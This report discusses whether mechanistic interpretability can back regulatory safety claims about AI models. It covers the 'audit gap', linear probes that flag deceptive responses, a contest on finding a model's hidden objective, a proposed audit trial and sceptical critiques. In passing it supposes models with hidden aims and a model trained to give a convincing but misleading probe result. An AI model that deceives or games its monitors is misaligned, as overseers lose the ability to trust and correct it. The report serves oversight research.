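Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's safety claims require and the access outside evaluators can normally get. They examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and discuss seven in detail. Each of the seven makes at least one claim that requires more access than evaluators can normally get. The worst match was California's SB-53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, whose claims about catastrophic risks would require internal access that independent evaluators do not currently have. These ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the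 original legal text.

One objection is that other industries manage serious risks without proving that every failure is absent. Aircraft makers, for example, combine tests with a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a given use. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. Another option is to control the model's surroundings so that it can do little harm even if it has a hidden aim. They see this as a useful addition, but it provides evidence about the safeguards, not the model.

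### How good the internal evidence is

The best results that Seth and Sankarapu cite come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In everyday use, that error rate would still produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

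A probe isn't a circuit, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

They also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it's weaker evidence for the tools themselves, because much of the advantage may have come from the data.

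Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support it with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects whether a prompt asks for such help
- a patching experiment that identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often
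- a comparison showing that the probe's signal or the circuit emerged during safety training.

An outside evaluator would repeat all three in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret. The evaluator or another independent body would set minimum standards in advance. For example, given one prompt that asks for dangerous help and one that doesn't, the probe would have to score the dangerous one higher at least 95% of the time. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

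This is a sensible way to find out whether outsiders can repeat such experiments. But it wouldn't solve the problem that motivated the proposal, because it covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses these requests." That excludes claims like "the model has no hidden aims."

The three kinds of evidence also overlap, because the third, the comparison, follows the same signal or circuit as one of the others. If the probe detected the wrong thing, the comparison might only show when that wrong thing emerged. A developer could train a model to produce a convincing probe result or a tidy circuit that has little to do with its behaviour in use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk.

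The trial is practical only for some models. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that current secure environments can handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models with more than 405 billion. The comparison with an earlier version also requires developers to share a model they may consider commercially sensitive.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. Experts in fields such as medicine or law would define what "safe" means, and technical auditors would then find and test the relevant circuits. The auditors would translate the results into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanation covers. After a repair, they would check that it lasts and has no harmful side effects.

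According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements. They can't find circuits automatically in large models, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into experts' concepts with a measured level of coverage. The second failure would matter more to a regulator. The claim "this circuit controls refusals" could be true for 60% of dangerous requests or for 99%, and the difference could determine whether the model is safe to release.

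*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, similarly concludes that the internal signals studies have found to control refusals in particular models can suggest useful tests, but do not certify that a model is safe overall. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent. A circuit has much the same limitation as a behavioural test, because finding one safe mechanism doesn't rule out a dangerous one elsewhere.

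### The sceptics

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is probably a mistaken approach. It compares advanced models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists forecast without tracking every molecule. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of a model's details, including the rare cases where accidents often happen.

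The essay also cites a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months examining how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found components that seemed to be involved, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The essay's point about rare cases is serious for regulators, who worry most about those cases. Its comparison with weather is less convincing for narrow questions, because an auditor can test whether one internal signal affects loan refusals without understanding the whole network. Also, some of the essay's examples of failure are saliency maps, which are feature attributions and not circuits.

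The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual circuits. That still requires access to the model's internals. Both sides therefore have reason to support giving auditors that access, though they disagree about what to look for.

Some supporters of internal audits share part of the concern. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's internals gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny. Lan and colleagues argue that researchers need to audit interpretability findings before governments or companies rely on them.

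### Whether a regulator has relied on a circuit

As of early December 2026, no public regulatory decision seems to have depended on a circuit. Annex IV, SR 26-2 and the IAIS paper don't call for one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention Anthropic's attribution graphs as a partial glimpse into a language model but do not suggest that supervisors require them.

A regulator may have considered a circuit explanation privately, since bank examinations are confidential and AI developers share some unpublished evidence with governments. However, Seth and Sankarapu report that outside evaluators with voluntary access to advanced models still get overwhelmingly behavioural evidence.

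One modest goal proposed for 2028 is that a developer could give EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour independent audit. The certificate would state how well a probe performed and how much an ablation changed the model's behaviour, but it would not need to contain a full circuit.
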